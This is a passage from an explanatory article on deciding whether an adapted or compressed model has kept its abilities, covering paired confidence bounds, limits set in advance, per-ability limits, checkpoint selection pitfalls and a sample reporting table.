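The last step is to release the result for every question and checkpoint. Singh examined 16 public claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. None had stated an acceptable difference in advance, and none came with question-by-question results for the tests it relied on. With such results, outsiders can correct a bad extraction rule or compute a paired interval. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) offers a free program that computes the interval from a simple table. A company that cannot publish its moderation images can still publish the verdict for each one under an anonymous number.

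### The acceptance rule

Before seeing any results, the developer should decide how large a loss is tolerable given what the model is for, and then find enough questions to detect a loss of that size. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) instead sets a two-point limit because its 2,000-item test can't resolve anything smaller, and it advises users with more at stake to choose a stricter one.

The model passes if even a pessimistic estimate of the loss is within the limit:

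observed loss + 1.645 · standard error ≤ limit

The rule uses the paired standard error, which depends on how many answers changed. Suppose the test has 5,000 questions, 15 per cent of the answers change, and the limit is 3 points. The standard error is about 0.55 points, so the rule adds 0.9 points to the observed loss.

| Answers lost | Answers gained | Observed loss (points) | Upper bound (points) | Result |
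|---|---|---|---|---|
| 425 | 325 | 2.0 | 2.9 | pass |
| 435 | 315 | 2.4 | 3.3 | fail |

Both observed losses are below 3 points, so both models would have passed a rule based on the estimate alone, such as Yuvion VL's three-point limit. A still weaker rule rejects a model only if its loss is statistically significantly above the limit. Here, a model with an observed loss of up to 3.9 points would pass that rule, and a smaller test would make the rule easier to pass.

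Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated the difference. Their simulated model had 32 abilities, each tested on 512 items, and one ability had fallen just beyond its limit. The weak rule, adjusted for the number of abilities, accepted the model 99.7 per cent of the time. A rule based on the estimates alone accepted it 41 per cent of the time, and a strict rule like the one above 2.6 per cent.

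The comparison should limit the fall in each ability as well as the fall in the average. If one of six abilities falls by 15 points and the others don't change, the average falls by only 2.5. Zhang, Wu and Qian explain that using several limits does not require a stricter threshold for each. An unacceptable model breaks at least one limit, and the test of that limit passes it no more than 5 per cent of the time. But requiring a model to pass every test also makes good models fail more often. A model with a 90 per cent chance of passing each of six independent tests has only a 53 per cent chance of passing them all.

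Developers also have to avoid testing many checkpoints and keeping one that passes. In another simulation, with 100 candidates, all slightly too damaged, this procedure accepted one of them 97.5 per cent of the time. Developers can instead choose the checkpoint on one set of questions and apply the rule once, on a fresh set.

A failed test does not prove that the model was damaged. When Zhang, Wu and Qian tried their procedure on small image classifiers, it rejected every update, including some that improved average accuracy, because there were too few test items. After a failed test, the developer can collect more questions or keep the old model. If several questions share a picture, the standard error has to account for this grouping. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives a version of the test for such data.

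The acceptance rule compares the new model with the starting checkpoint, because users will notice the total loss whatever caused it. A claim about the training recipe, such as "60 per cent replay prevents forgetting", also needs the control run and the repeated seeds. The table below illustrates both uses with invented results for one ability.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | exact name and version; instruction-tuned; text scores from before vision training included |
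| Domain run | 4 billion domain and 6 billion general tokens; learning rate; parts frozen |
| Control run | same checkpoint and settings; 10 billion general tokens |
| Other runs | domain-only, 4 billion tokens; second seed for the domain run and the control |
| Test conditions | prompts, decoding, length limit and extraction program published; identical for all checkpoints |
| Contamination | 12 overlapping questions removed; no official training questions used |
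| Ability and number of questions | text reasoning; 5,000 |
| Limit, set in advance | 3.0 points |
| Scores: start, control, domain run, domain-only | 62.0, 61.2, 60.0, 54.0 |
| Answers lost and gained since the start | 8.5% lost, 6.5% gained |
| Loss since the start, with upper bound | 2.0 points; at most 2.9; pass |
| Effect of the domain data, by seed | −1.2 and −0.9 points |
| Effect of the general data | +6.0 points |
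| Moderation recall and false alarms | recall 71% before and 94% after, both with 1% of harmless posts flagged |
| Opposite-policy pairs, both verdicts right | 48% before, 55% after |
| Question-by-question results | link to the file |
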